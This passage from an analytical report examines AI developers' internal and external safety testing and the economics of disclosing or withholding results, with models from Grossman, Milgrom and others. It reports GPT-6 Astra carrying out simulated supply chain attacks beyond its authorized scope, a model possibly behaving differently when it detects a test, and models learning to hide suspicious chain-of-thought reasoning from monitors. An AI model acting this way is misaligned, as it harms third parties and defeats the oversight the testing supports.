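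The external test matters much more when a flaw would be catastrophic. Suppose a flawed launch loses 5,000 instead of 500. Even after an internal pass, the 1.2% chance of a flaw makes launching worse than fixing, so the internal result alone cannot change the decision and is worth nothing. The external result alone is also worth nothing. If the developer launches only when the model passes both tests, and the tests miss flaws independently, the pair is worth about 20. That value depends heavily on whether external testers catch flaws that the internal test misses.

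METR caught a problem in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Part of Anthropic's argument relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which people and automatic monitors can check for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious parts and still act on them.

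METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had filled in for GPT-5. In one item, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Staff had miscommunicated about how the company's training methods might affect the chain of thought. Anthropic revised parts of the report.

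METR found this by asking Anthropic a precise question and then asking for more detail, so somebody at the company had to go and find out. METR had less access than Anthropic's staff and did not use a better test. A company's knowledge may be spread across teams that have not shared it with each other.

After the correction, METR still agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was low, partly because the models were not very capable. Both models were already in use, so no release decision depended on the correction. It mattered more for future training. METR had recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought, and it found the steps Anthropic suggested for later models promising. The review also improved the report in other ways, and the number of issues METR listed fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft of its review to 3 and 9 in the final version.

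METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

### Flaws found by government testers

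In May 2025 AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports that AISI submitted before the two products were released that summer. Some were about configuration errors that let malicious content through without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters, and then AISI tested again.

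The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent too, but found two flaws while testing the released version. Its staff thought at first that attackers could not exploit the flaws. The staff then combined the flaws with another technique to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have given a skilled attacker control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The finding was useful, but it would have been worth more before release, when no users had been exposed.

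Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. Both institutes tested early versions of Anthropic's filters before the release of Opus 4 and 4.1, and they found vulnerabilities before and after release. After one of these findings, Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture because patching the single weakness would not have fixed the underlying problem.

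In these cases, the companies' own tests had missed flaws, including some serious enough to justify a redesign. This is not enough to conclude that outsiders find more than insiders for the same effort, because both companies wrote their own accounts and chose the examples, and neither reported how many flaws its staff had found over the same period.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring while working inside the company in July and August 2026.

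### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

Internal and external tests can also differ on which of two models behaves better. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a further OpenAI finding that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

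AISI had tested Astra before release and got the opposite ranking. It gave the models a security exercise inside a simulation and checked whether they attacked software outside the exercise's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people build on) in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

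Both sets of results may be accurate. OpenAI's simulation used tasks from its own coding work, while AISI drew on past incidents to look for a particular kind of failure. AISI had also switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, and it warned that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still carried out complete attacks, but only occasionally.

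A customer deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised would want both results. Socket points out that OpenAI described independent findings of simulated supply chain attacks in the model's system card but left them out of its launch announcement. OpenAI therefore had this evidence at release, but people who read only the announcement saw just the favourable comparison.

### Do insiders still know better?

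Developers can reply that a few discoveries by outsiders do not make external tests better in general. Their own staff know the model better and can spend far more on elicitation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests.

External testers acknowledge that their results may understate what a model can do. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI described the results as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more. Help Net Security's *AI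 models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that larger budgets, better software tools or a human guiding the model could have raised the results.

A router that AISI had misconfigured made the same test easier than intended, by letting the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the error itself, but the error shows that an external result can overstate a danger as well as understate it.

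Weak elicitation matters most when a result looks reassuring. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model which cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while a model which can do it may still be harmless. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. But a failed test is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. In its 2025 checklist, METR had to ask Anthropic to confirm that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company.

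So the reply is largely right about elicitation, and a developer that could have only one of the two tests for its own decisions would usually be wise to choose the internal one. But the reply is weaker as an argument against outside testing, because better elicitation would not have corrected Anthropic's mistaken answer on training pressure. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that external experts help it spot "issues we might otherwise miss".

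Part of the insiders' advantage also comes from access, which a developer can share. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Anthropic gave both institutes documentation of its safeguards and live scores from its filters. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls this kind of access necessary for the work. In the example, more access raises the external test's sensitivity from 60% towards 90% without giving customers less reason to believe the result.

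Companies can also withhold access altogether. AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The article also cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold the models they launched later that month from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published the article.

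## When silence counts as bad news

A developer that dislikes one of its test results can usually leave it unpublished. How much this helps the developer depends on what customers and officials conclude when they see nothing, and under certain conditions it doesn't help. Grossman (1981) proved this for a seller whose statements buyers can check, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Milgrom (1981) gave essentially the same proof in the language of game theory, in *Good News and Bad News*. An AI developer with a private test result is in much the same position as the sellers in these papers.

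### How silence unravels

Suppose developers' models are spread evenly in safety from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), and each developer has measured its own model exactly. Customers pay a price equal to the safety they expect, so a model they expect to be 0.7 sells for 0.7.

If no developer publishes, customers pay the average, 0.5, for every model. A developer whose model is worth 0.9 can publish and collect 0.9 instead, and every other developer above 0.5 also gains by publishing. Customers then know that a silent developer's model is worth between 0 and 0.5, so they pay 0.25 for it. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing too, and the price of a silent developer's model falls to 0.125. After ten rounds it is below 0.001. Only a developer whose model is worth 0 has no reason to publish, because it gets nothing either way.

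Customers pay every silent developer the average for the group. The best developer in the group has a model worth more than that, so it would gain by publishing, unless the group's models are all equally bad. A customer who works this out can treat a developer's silence as a 0 from the start, without watching these rounds happen.

The same reasoning covers vague statements. Grossman's example is a box that might hold up to 100 apples, sold by someone who cannot lie but can label it as vaguely as they like. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By this rule, anyone who thought faster AI research was riskier should have read Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" as just under 2, which was its private estimate. METR's complaint about that wording makes sense only if some readers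 do not reason this way.

The proof depends on five conditions:

- The developer has a result, and customers know that it has one.
- Customers can check whatever the developer publishes, so it can hide the truth but cannot lie.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- Customers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Everyone agrees which results are better, and the developer always wants a higher rating.

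Grossman's argument does not depend on competition or reputation. He chose a monopolist who would never meet the buyer again, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. He concluded that if disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing to a law against lying. He also wrote that the proof fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

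In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom excludes one outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and so the salesman never gives a useful one, because it requires the buyer to disregard helpful information. In every other outcome, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

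Milgrom acknowledged that he was making a strong assumption that the buyer can check both the product data and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Checking that statement when it comes from an AI company is the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe, and no outside evaluator has yet solved it.

Some facts are too hard to check, such as how much effort staff put into a test. Grossman suggested using a warranty in such cases. A seller who promises full compensation for any breakdown doesn't need to prove the product's quality, because the buyer is equally well off whether or not it breaks. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, the buyer should suspect a poor product. This works when both sides can see a breakdown and the seller can afford to pay for it. A developer could offer such a warranty against a model that deletes a customer's files,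 but no company could compensate the victims of a biological attack.

### When publishing has a price

Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure in 1983. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the model for accounting students, and solving it for the developers above takes one equation.

Suppose publishing costs c, and a developer of quality T is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, customers pay T and it keeps T − c. If it stays silent, customers pay the average quality of developers between 0 and T, which is T/2. These payoffs are equal when T = 2c, so developers with quality above 2c publish and those below it do not.

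If publishing costs c = 0.1, developers publish only scores above 0.2. A developer whose model scores 0.5 keeps 0.4 after publishing, more than the 0.1 it would get by staying silent. A developer whose model scores 0.15 would keep only 0.05, so it stays silent. Four in five developers publish, and customers still treat silence as bad news, though no longer as the worst possible news. If the cost reaches 0.5, no one publishes, because even a perfect model would leave its developer with no more than the average price.

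Developers as a group lose from this. Customers are right on average, so the average price across all models is 0.5 whether or not anyone publishes. Four fifths of developers pay 0.1 to publish, which averages 0.08 per developer. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. But once it has a good result, it has a reason to break that commitment.

Better tests should also lead to more disclosure, even if nothing else changes, because a developer with a good result has more to gain from showing it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises two of Verrecchia's findings: firms withhold more when disclosure costs more, and less when their information is more precise. Suppose a crude test can move customers' estimate of a model only between 0.4 and 0.6. With the same cost of 0.1, the threshold solves T − 0.1 = (0.4 + T)/2, which gives 0.6, so no one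 publishes. A better test that can move the estimate between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a threshold of 0.5, and half of the developers publish, compared with four in five under the exact test.

For an AI company, the main drawback of disclosure is usually what its rivals would learn, which was part of Anthropic's case for the redactions in METR's November assessment. But rivals would learn far less from a bare statement that a model stayed below a danger threshold than from a figure for training efficiency. If companies are silent because of what rivals would learn, a missing pass or fail result is more worrying than a missing training detail.

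The model also gives a reason to let an outside evaluator read the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion. If this arrangement cut the cost of credible disclosure from 0.1 to 0.02, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.04, and 96% of developers would disclose. The public would have to trust the evaluator.

Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that the cost of disclosure should depend on what the firm has to disclose. If disclosure costs a developer 30% of its model's value, perhaps because rivals copy whatever works, the best developer in any silent group up to T would keep 0.7T by publishing and get 0.5T by staying silent. It therefore publishes, and unravelling proceeds to the bottom as if there were no cost. If disclosure cost 60%, even the developer with a perfect model would keep only 0.4, less than the 0.5 it gets when everyone is silent, so no one would publish.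 With a proportional cost, then, either all developers publish or none do, including those with the best results, whereas with a fixed cost the developers with bad results stay silent.

Ordinary companies sometimes withhold facts they are known to have. Smith cites a 2007 study by Berger and Hann of companies that were reluctant to report how each part of the business was performing. Managers have this breakdown in their internal accounts, so ignorance cannot explain the silence. Berger and Hann attributed it partly to the cost of informing competitors and partly to conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders. Smith also cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, which found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer when asked for amounts of money, places or dates. An AI developer that declines to discuss an unreleased model's scores is in a similar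 position, since everyone knows it has some.

Both of Berger and Hann's explanations could apply to AI. Managers who want to protect a launch date or their own bonuses can cite trade secrets as easily as managers who have real secrets to protect.

### When no one knows whether a result exists

Managers also keep quiet about facts that competitors could not use, which commercial secrecy doesn't explain. One explanation, from Dye (1985) in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager has no information or is withholding bad news, so managers disclose only part of what they know.

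Suppose a developer has a result with probability p, and a developer without one cannot prove that it has none. Customers who see silence are then looking at a mixture of two groups. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their models are worth 0.5 on average. A further share pT have a result below the threshold and are hiding it, and theirs are worth T/2 on average. The price of a silent developer's model is the average over both groups:

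[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

A developer exactly at the threshold gets the same whether it publishes or not, so this price must equal T. Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

The table shows what happens to 100 developers at three values of p.

| Chance that a result exists | Lowest result anyone publishes | Publish | Hide a result | Have no result |
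|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

If there is a 50% chance that a developer has a result, a silent developer probably has none to share. Customers pay 0.41 for its model, and developers hiding much worse results get the same price. If the chance is 90%, more than two thirds of silent developers are hiding a result. Even if customers see only a 1% chance that no test took place, developers keep 9 in 100 results private.

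This hurts developers with no result, because customers value their models at 0.41 or less, although they are worth 0.5 on average. The difference benefits the developers who are hiding bad results.

AI companies' testing programmes vary widely and outsiders see little of them, so p differs from one danger to another. Every leading developer tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, so if a system card left this out, readers would have good reason to suspect a bad result. They have less reason to be suspicious if a company has not published, say, a survey of how much its models deceive each other, because it may never have run one. The theory therefore predicts more hidden results for new and unusual risks, where customers cannot tell whether a company has run any tests.

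It also predicts that publishing a list of the tests a developer has run, without any results, would increase disclosure. Everyone could then distinguish a developer that withholds a result from one that never ran the test. In the first row of the table, all 50 developers with results would publish, instead of 29. The 50 without results would also gain, because customers would pay 0.5 for their models.

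Grossman argued that if buyers know which facts matter, they can ask about them and infer bad news when a seller refuses to answer. This fails, he said, when buyers have "no idea of what to ask". METR knew enough to ask Anthropic precisely about training pressure, and a list of tests would let people with less expertise ask similar questions.

However, a developer could leave an embarrassing test off the list, so the prediction holds only if someone can confirm that the list is complete. With such a check, no law would be needed to make developers publish their lists. Those that had not run a test would choose to prove it, because the proof raises the price of their model from 0.41 to 0.5. Customers would then know that the developers still silent all had results, and unravelling would start again.

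One drawback of the list is that it removes a reward for testing, which may change which tests developers choose to run. While customers are unsure whether a developer has run the test, a developer that runs it receives 0.59 on average, because it can hide a bad result, and one that does not receives 0.41. With a complete list, both receive 0.5 on average.

Frequent disclosure is not a sign of a safer developer. Smith shows that if quality follows a normal distribution, the share of results that firms publish in this model does not depend on their average quality. The same is true of the even spread used here. If everyone knew that one developer's models always fell between 0.5 and 1, the threshold at p = 0.5 would rise from 0.41 to 0.71, and the developer would still publish the best 59% of its results. Customers would expect more from it, so it would hide some results that another developer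 would publish.

Outside testing can sometimes expose a developer that has been hiding a result. Kwon notes that if investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are not quite so bad, the managers reveal that they were withholding it. Suppose a developer has kept quiet about a result of 0.3, and customers pay 0.41. An outside evaluator then publishes a finding that lowers customers' estimate to 0.2. The developer now gains by publishing its result, but customers can see from the test's date that it had the result all along.

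### Readers who think the best of silence

Now suppose that not all customers draw the right conclusion from silence. A share a of them assume that a silent developer's model is average and would pay 0.5 for it. The rest work out that the silent group's true average is T/2 and would pay that. If the developer sells to both kinds in proportion, it earns 0.5a + (1 − a)T/2 by staying silent. Setting this equal to T gives a threshold of T = a/(1 + a).

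If every customer is trusting, half of the developers stay silent, and customers pay 0.5 for models worth 0.25 on average. If half of the customers are trusting, a third of developers stay silent. Trusting customers still pay 0.5 for the silent developers' models, which are now worth about 0.17 on average, so they overpay by about 0.33. They lose more per purchase when fewer customers are trusting, because only developers with worse models still benefit from staying silent.

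Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, used a laboratory experiment to test how people interpret silence. In a two-person game, the sender knew a quality score and could either report it truthfully or withhold it. The receiver had to act without knowing the score if the sender withheld it. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected each other to do, to distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless choices.

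Senders reported favourable scores and withheld less favourable ones, and they disclosed less often than the unravelling argument predicts. Receivers underestimated how bad the withheld scores were. Their choices matched their stated beliefs, so the error was in what they believed about silence. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and the senders who withheld most were those who expected to benefit from it, so withholding was a sensible response to receivers' leniency.

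The experiment directly challenges Grossman's claim that buyers need no experience with the seller because they can reason their way to the answer. Its receivers were not sceptical enough unless they received repeated feedback. Laboratory players have less at stake than a hospital or an insurer, and professional buyers may be more careful. But AI customers get very little such feedback. A customer who buys a model after reading an incomplete system card will seldom learn what the missing result was, so it will rarely find out that it judged the model too generously.

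Many customers draw no conclusion from silence because they never notice that anything is missing, as was the case for those who read only OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Specialists can be generous too. For example, thezvi presumed that Anthropic's August report had not left out the worst. Grossman's buyer would have presumed that it had, but honest companies would then get no credit for anything they could not prove.

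Receivers in the laboratory did make better inferences when Jin and colleagues showed them how often senders disclosed at each quality score. The AI equivalent would be a record of how often developers had published good, middling and bad results. Someone would have to see the unpublished results to compile it, perhaps an auditor who had access to several companies and reported only the totals.

Limited attention is a problem even for suitably suspicious readers. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the available pieces of data, and found that the seller reports the k most favourable. The buyer's best response is to assume that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. If a summary of ten tests reports only three scores, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, a careful reader should assume that the other seven are no higher than 0.8. If those seven are spread evenly between 0 and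 0.8, they average 0.4, and the average for all ten is about 0.55. A reader who looks only at the three reported scores would estimate the average at 0.88.

### One threshold, three explanations

If no developer ever publishes a result below 0.2, the reason could be a disclosure cost of 0.1, a 94% chance that results exist, or an audience in which one customer in four is trusting. To outsiders, the published results look the same in all three cases except for their number.

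Each reason for silence calls for a different remedy. Confidential review would help if the developer were protecting trade secrets, but it would do little about inattentive customers. A verified list of tests would address doubts about whether results exist, but a developer worried only about trade secrets would publish the list and still withhold the results. If customers had been too trusting, teaching them to be more suspicious would lower the threshold for disclosure, but it would unfairly punish a developer that had no result to disclose.

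The causes of silence probably overlap. A company that wants to hide a bad result has a strong incentive to cite commercial secrecy, and a trusting customer is likely to accept that explanation.

### Good news for whom?

All of these models assume that results run along a single scale from bad to good. Grossman orders products by what buyers would pay for them, and his buyers are identical. He acknowledges a problem in extending his results to many types of consumer. Milgrom's definition of good news is similarly strict, since one piece of evidence is more favourable than another only if it raises everyone's estimate of quality, whatever they believed beforehand.

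AI test results often fail this condition because audiences disagree about which result is worst. If a model scores high on a hacking test, an investor may see a product that will sell, while a regulator may see one that could be used as a weapon. A security company might see both. If the developer publishes nothing, an investor who assumes the worst concludes that the model is weak, while a regulator who assumes the worst concludes that it is dangerous.

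Accounting researchers have studied a similar conflict between investors and competitors. Smith describes a 1990 paper by Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so after good news. In some of the outcomes Wagenhofer found, the firm discloses only moderate results.

The same thing can happen with a regulator. Suppose investors pay a developer according to its model's capability, again spread evenly from 0 to 1. A regulator will restrict any model whose capability it expects to be above 0.8, and the restriction costs the developer 1, as much as a perfect score could earn. No developer above 0.8 will publish. Because the silent developers now include some with very capable models, investors pay silent developers more, so developers with weak models stay silent too. In the end, developers below 0.43 or above 0.8 stay silent, and their average capability is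 0.43. The other 37% publish. The regulator doesn't restrict the silent developers because their average is well under 0.8, although almost a third of them are above that limit.

Developers disclose again if the regulator restricts every model whose developer is silent. Those scoring below 0.8 then publish to escape the restriction, and those above 0.8 are restricted either way, so they might as well publish to impress investors. Smith reports a related finding by Darrough and Stoughton that a firm worried about a new competitor tends to disclose good news fully when the competitor is likely to enter anyway, but may keep quiet when the competitor's decision depends on what the firm reveals. By this reasoning, AI developers are likely to be most secretive about high capability scores while regulators are still undecided. However, a regulator that treats silence as a sign of danger would also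 restrict developers who have no result to share, including small companies that could not afford the test.

The models also don't easily explain why managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who fitted voluntary disclosure models to companies' earnings forecasts and could not account for how often the forecasts contained bad news. The standard models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price. A manager who also worries about lawsuits or wants a reputation for candour may disclose results well below the threshold. Anthropic's admission about its biological-weapons filters is hard to explain as an attempt to raise customers' opinion of the company in the short term.

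## Choosing which tests to run and which results to show

A developer decides whether to run a test, how hard its staff should try to bring out the AI model's abilities and, if they run the test more than once, which run to report. Outsiders seldom see these decisions. The disclosure models so far leave out these decisions and treat a test result as something a developer either has or lacks.

### Whether to test at all

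Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described a paradox in which a seller who can test its product will test it and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but might do neither if disclosure is mandatory. Their model assumes that testing is free.

The earlier example shows how this can happen if no developer knows how safe its model is until it tests. Models are spread evenly in safety from 0 to 1, and customers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. If disclosure is voluntary and customers believe that nobody has tested, they pay 0.5 for every model. A developer that quietly tests can publish a result above 0.5 and hide one below it. It gets 0.75 on average when it publishes and 0.5 when it hides the result, or 0.625 overall, which is more than the 0.5 it would get without testing. Once customers realise this, they stop paying 0.5 for models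 without published results, and unravelling pushes every developer to test and publish.

If the law instead requires developers to publish any result they have, outsiders know that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested. As with a complete list of tests, developers then get 0.5 on average whether or not they test, so even a small cost deters them from testing. If a test costs 0.05, every developer tests when publishing is voluntary, but none does when it is mandatory.

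Whether that is a loss depends on what people can do with the result. In this example the result changes only the price, so under the voluntary rule each developer spends 0.05 and no model becomes safer. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished such "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. He concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. He thought letting buyers keep silent might be necessary to encourage useful research.

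His conclusion about sellers also holds when test results are useful to customers. Suppose customers can adapt their safeguards to any published result, which makes a tested model worth 0.08 more to them. A developer that must disclose its results can charge 0.08 more on average if it tests, so it tests whenever the cost is below 0.08, which is exactly when the test is worth running. A developer that is allowed to withhold results also profits from hiding bad ones, so it would pay up to about 0.17 for the same test.

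Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result requires two assumptions: the buyer and seller know equally little before the test, and the seller has all the bargaining power, so it can charge the information's full value. The second assumption is especially doubtful for dangerous AI capabilities. If a test prevents a biological attack, most of the benefit goes to people who would have been victims, and they pay the developer nothing.

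### When a right to silence produces more information

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that can charge for only part of the value of their information. If the demand curve is a straight line and disclosure is mandatory, a firm gains half of what its testing is worth to society, so firms test too little. Letting firms stay silent about their results partly corrects this, because it raises the reward for testing and makes customers suspicious of firms that have not tested.

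In their model, firms have different testing costs, do not initially know their products' risks, and can prove their test results. Customers cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested, but the state sometimes can, because it can compel testimony and demand documents. Firms do not have to compensate customers for harm. If they had to compensate customers fully, customers would no longer care about the risk, and the two disclosure rules would have the same effect.

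Under these assumptions, firms always test more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, but either rule can be better for society. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

Suppose half of 100 developers can run a test at a cost of 0.10 and the other half cannot run it. Under voluntary disclosure, 50 developers test, 29 publish their results and 21 hide them, as in the earlier table. A duty to disclose is meant to bring out the 21 hidden results, and it does so if the test is also worth more than 0.10 to developers for their own decisions. All 50 then still run the test, and the number of published results rises from 29 to 50. If the test's only use is to impress customers, all 50 developers stop testing under the duty, and the public loses the 29 results it had.

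The BSA's warning that forced publication would weaken internal testing is most plausible for tests a company could do without. A developer that needs a biological-weapons test to decide on safeguards will probably run it anyway. It could more easily drop an exploratory study of a risk that no customer has asked about, even though new dangers would first appear in such studies.

Bar-Gill and Porat add that sellers often suspect something before they test. In their example, a homeowner suspects there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor to check. If sellers must disclose and a buyer could repair the damage, owners whose houses are probably sound pay for surveys to set themselves apart. Owners who suspect water avoid the survey so that buyers will assume their houses are average. As a result, the houses that would benefit most from a survey don't get one. An AI company whose staff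 have seen worrying signs in a model has the same reason to avoid a formal test.

When disclosure is voluntary, more of these owners investigate, but they keep bad results to themselves. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure is therefore still the better rule. Voluntary disclosure can be better if the seller can fix the problem before the sale, as an AI developer often can, because a bad result kept private may still lead to a safer product. They also consider a compromise that requires disclosure only after the sale, which encourages more testing than a duty to disclose beforehand but less than voluntary disclosure.

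They also note that voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory if a buyer directly asks whether the seller tested and got bad results, and the law requires a truthful answer.

Penalties for silence can backfire even when testing is not at issue. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) found that a seller discloses less often as the damages for withholding an estimate rise or detection becomes more likely. This is probably because buyers pay more for a silent seller's asset when they expect compensation if the seller was hiding something.

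### How hard to try

A developer that has decided to test can still choose a test that is unlikely to find anything. If a model succeeds at each of 100 dangerous tasks on 5% of its attempts, it will solve about 5 tasks when staff allow one attempt per task, about 40 with ten attempts, and about 92 with fifty. If the danger limit is 50 tasks, the number of attempts alone determines whether the model exceeds it.

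Companies have an incentive to score high on some tests and low on others. A company gains from making more attempts and using better tools on a coding benchmark that customers watch, but from stopping early on a test of whether its model can help with weapons. Staff may skew results this way without intending to mislead. If they look for bugs only when a score is alarming, they will fix the errors that make the model look dangerous and leave in those that make it look safe.

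A duty to disclose results does not oblige anyone to test thoroughly, and rules that prescribe a specific test tend to leave related risks untested. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic.

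Sellers may also prefer tests that reveal little. The economics paper *Test Design* concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the information, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. A system card that says only that a model "did not reach the threshold" reports this kind of pass/fail result. Readers cannot tell how demanding the test was unless they also know the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

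### The best of ten runs

Test scores vary from run to run because a model's answers are partly random. Suppose a model's true score is 50, and scores from single runs follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 4. A developer that runs the test several times and reports the highest score will report these scores on average:

| Number of runs | Average excess of the best run, in standard deviations | Average reported score |
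|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 56.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 58.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 59.0 |

With ten runs, the reported score is about 6 points too high, even though every run was conducted honestly. The average of those runs would typically differ from the true score by just over 1 point. Readers can subtract the 6 points if they know there were ten runs, but not if they see only the score of 56.

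For a danger test, the developer would pick the lowest run instead. If the limit is 50 and the model's true score is 54, a single run falls below the limit 16% of the time. With ten runs, the chance that at least one falls below it is 82%.

### Twenty-seven variants of one model

The best-documented case of such selection involves a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

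"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could then publish the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, it counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. The paper found none from academic labs. It did not have access to the private scores, so it could not measure how much Meta gained.

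To estimate the possible gain, they entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

They also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently. In one place, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 versions raises it by about 50. Testing more versions should produce a larger gain, so the two figures cannot come from the same simulation, and neither reliably measures what happened on the site.

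The site's operators disputed this part of the work in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They put the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the simulated gain depended on a spread between versions that Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. They also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise.

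That is correct, but choosing the best of several scores favors those that ordinary noise has pushed up. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the best score among 27 identical copies of a model would be about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's lower figure is plausible for scores based on more votes, which are less noisy.

A better argument for the operators is that voting continues after release, so a version that won by luck will lose its advantage as new votes arrive. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A score in a system card isn't corrected this way, because nobody keeps running the test.

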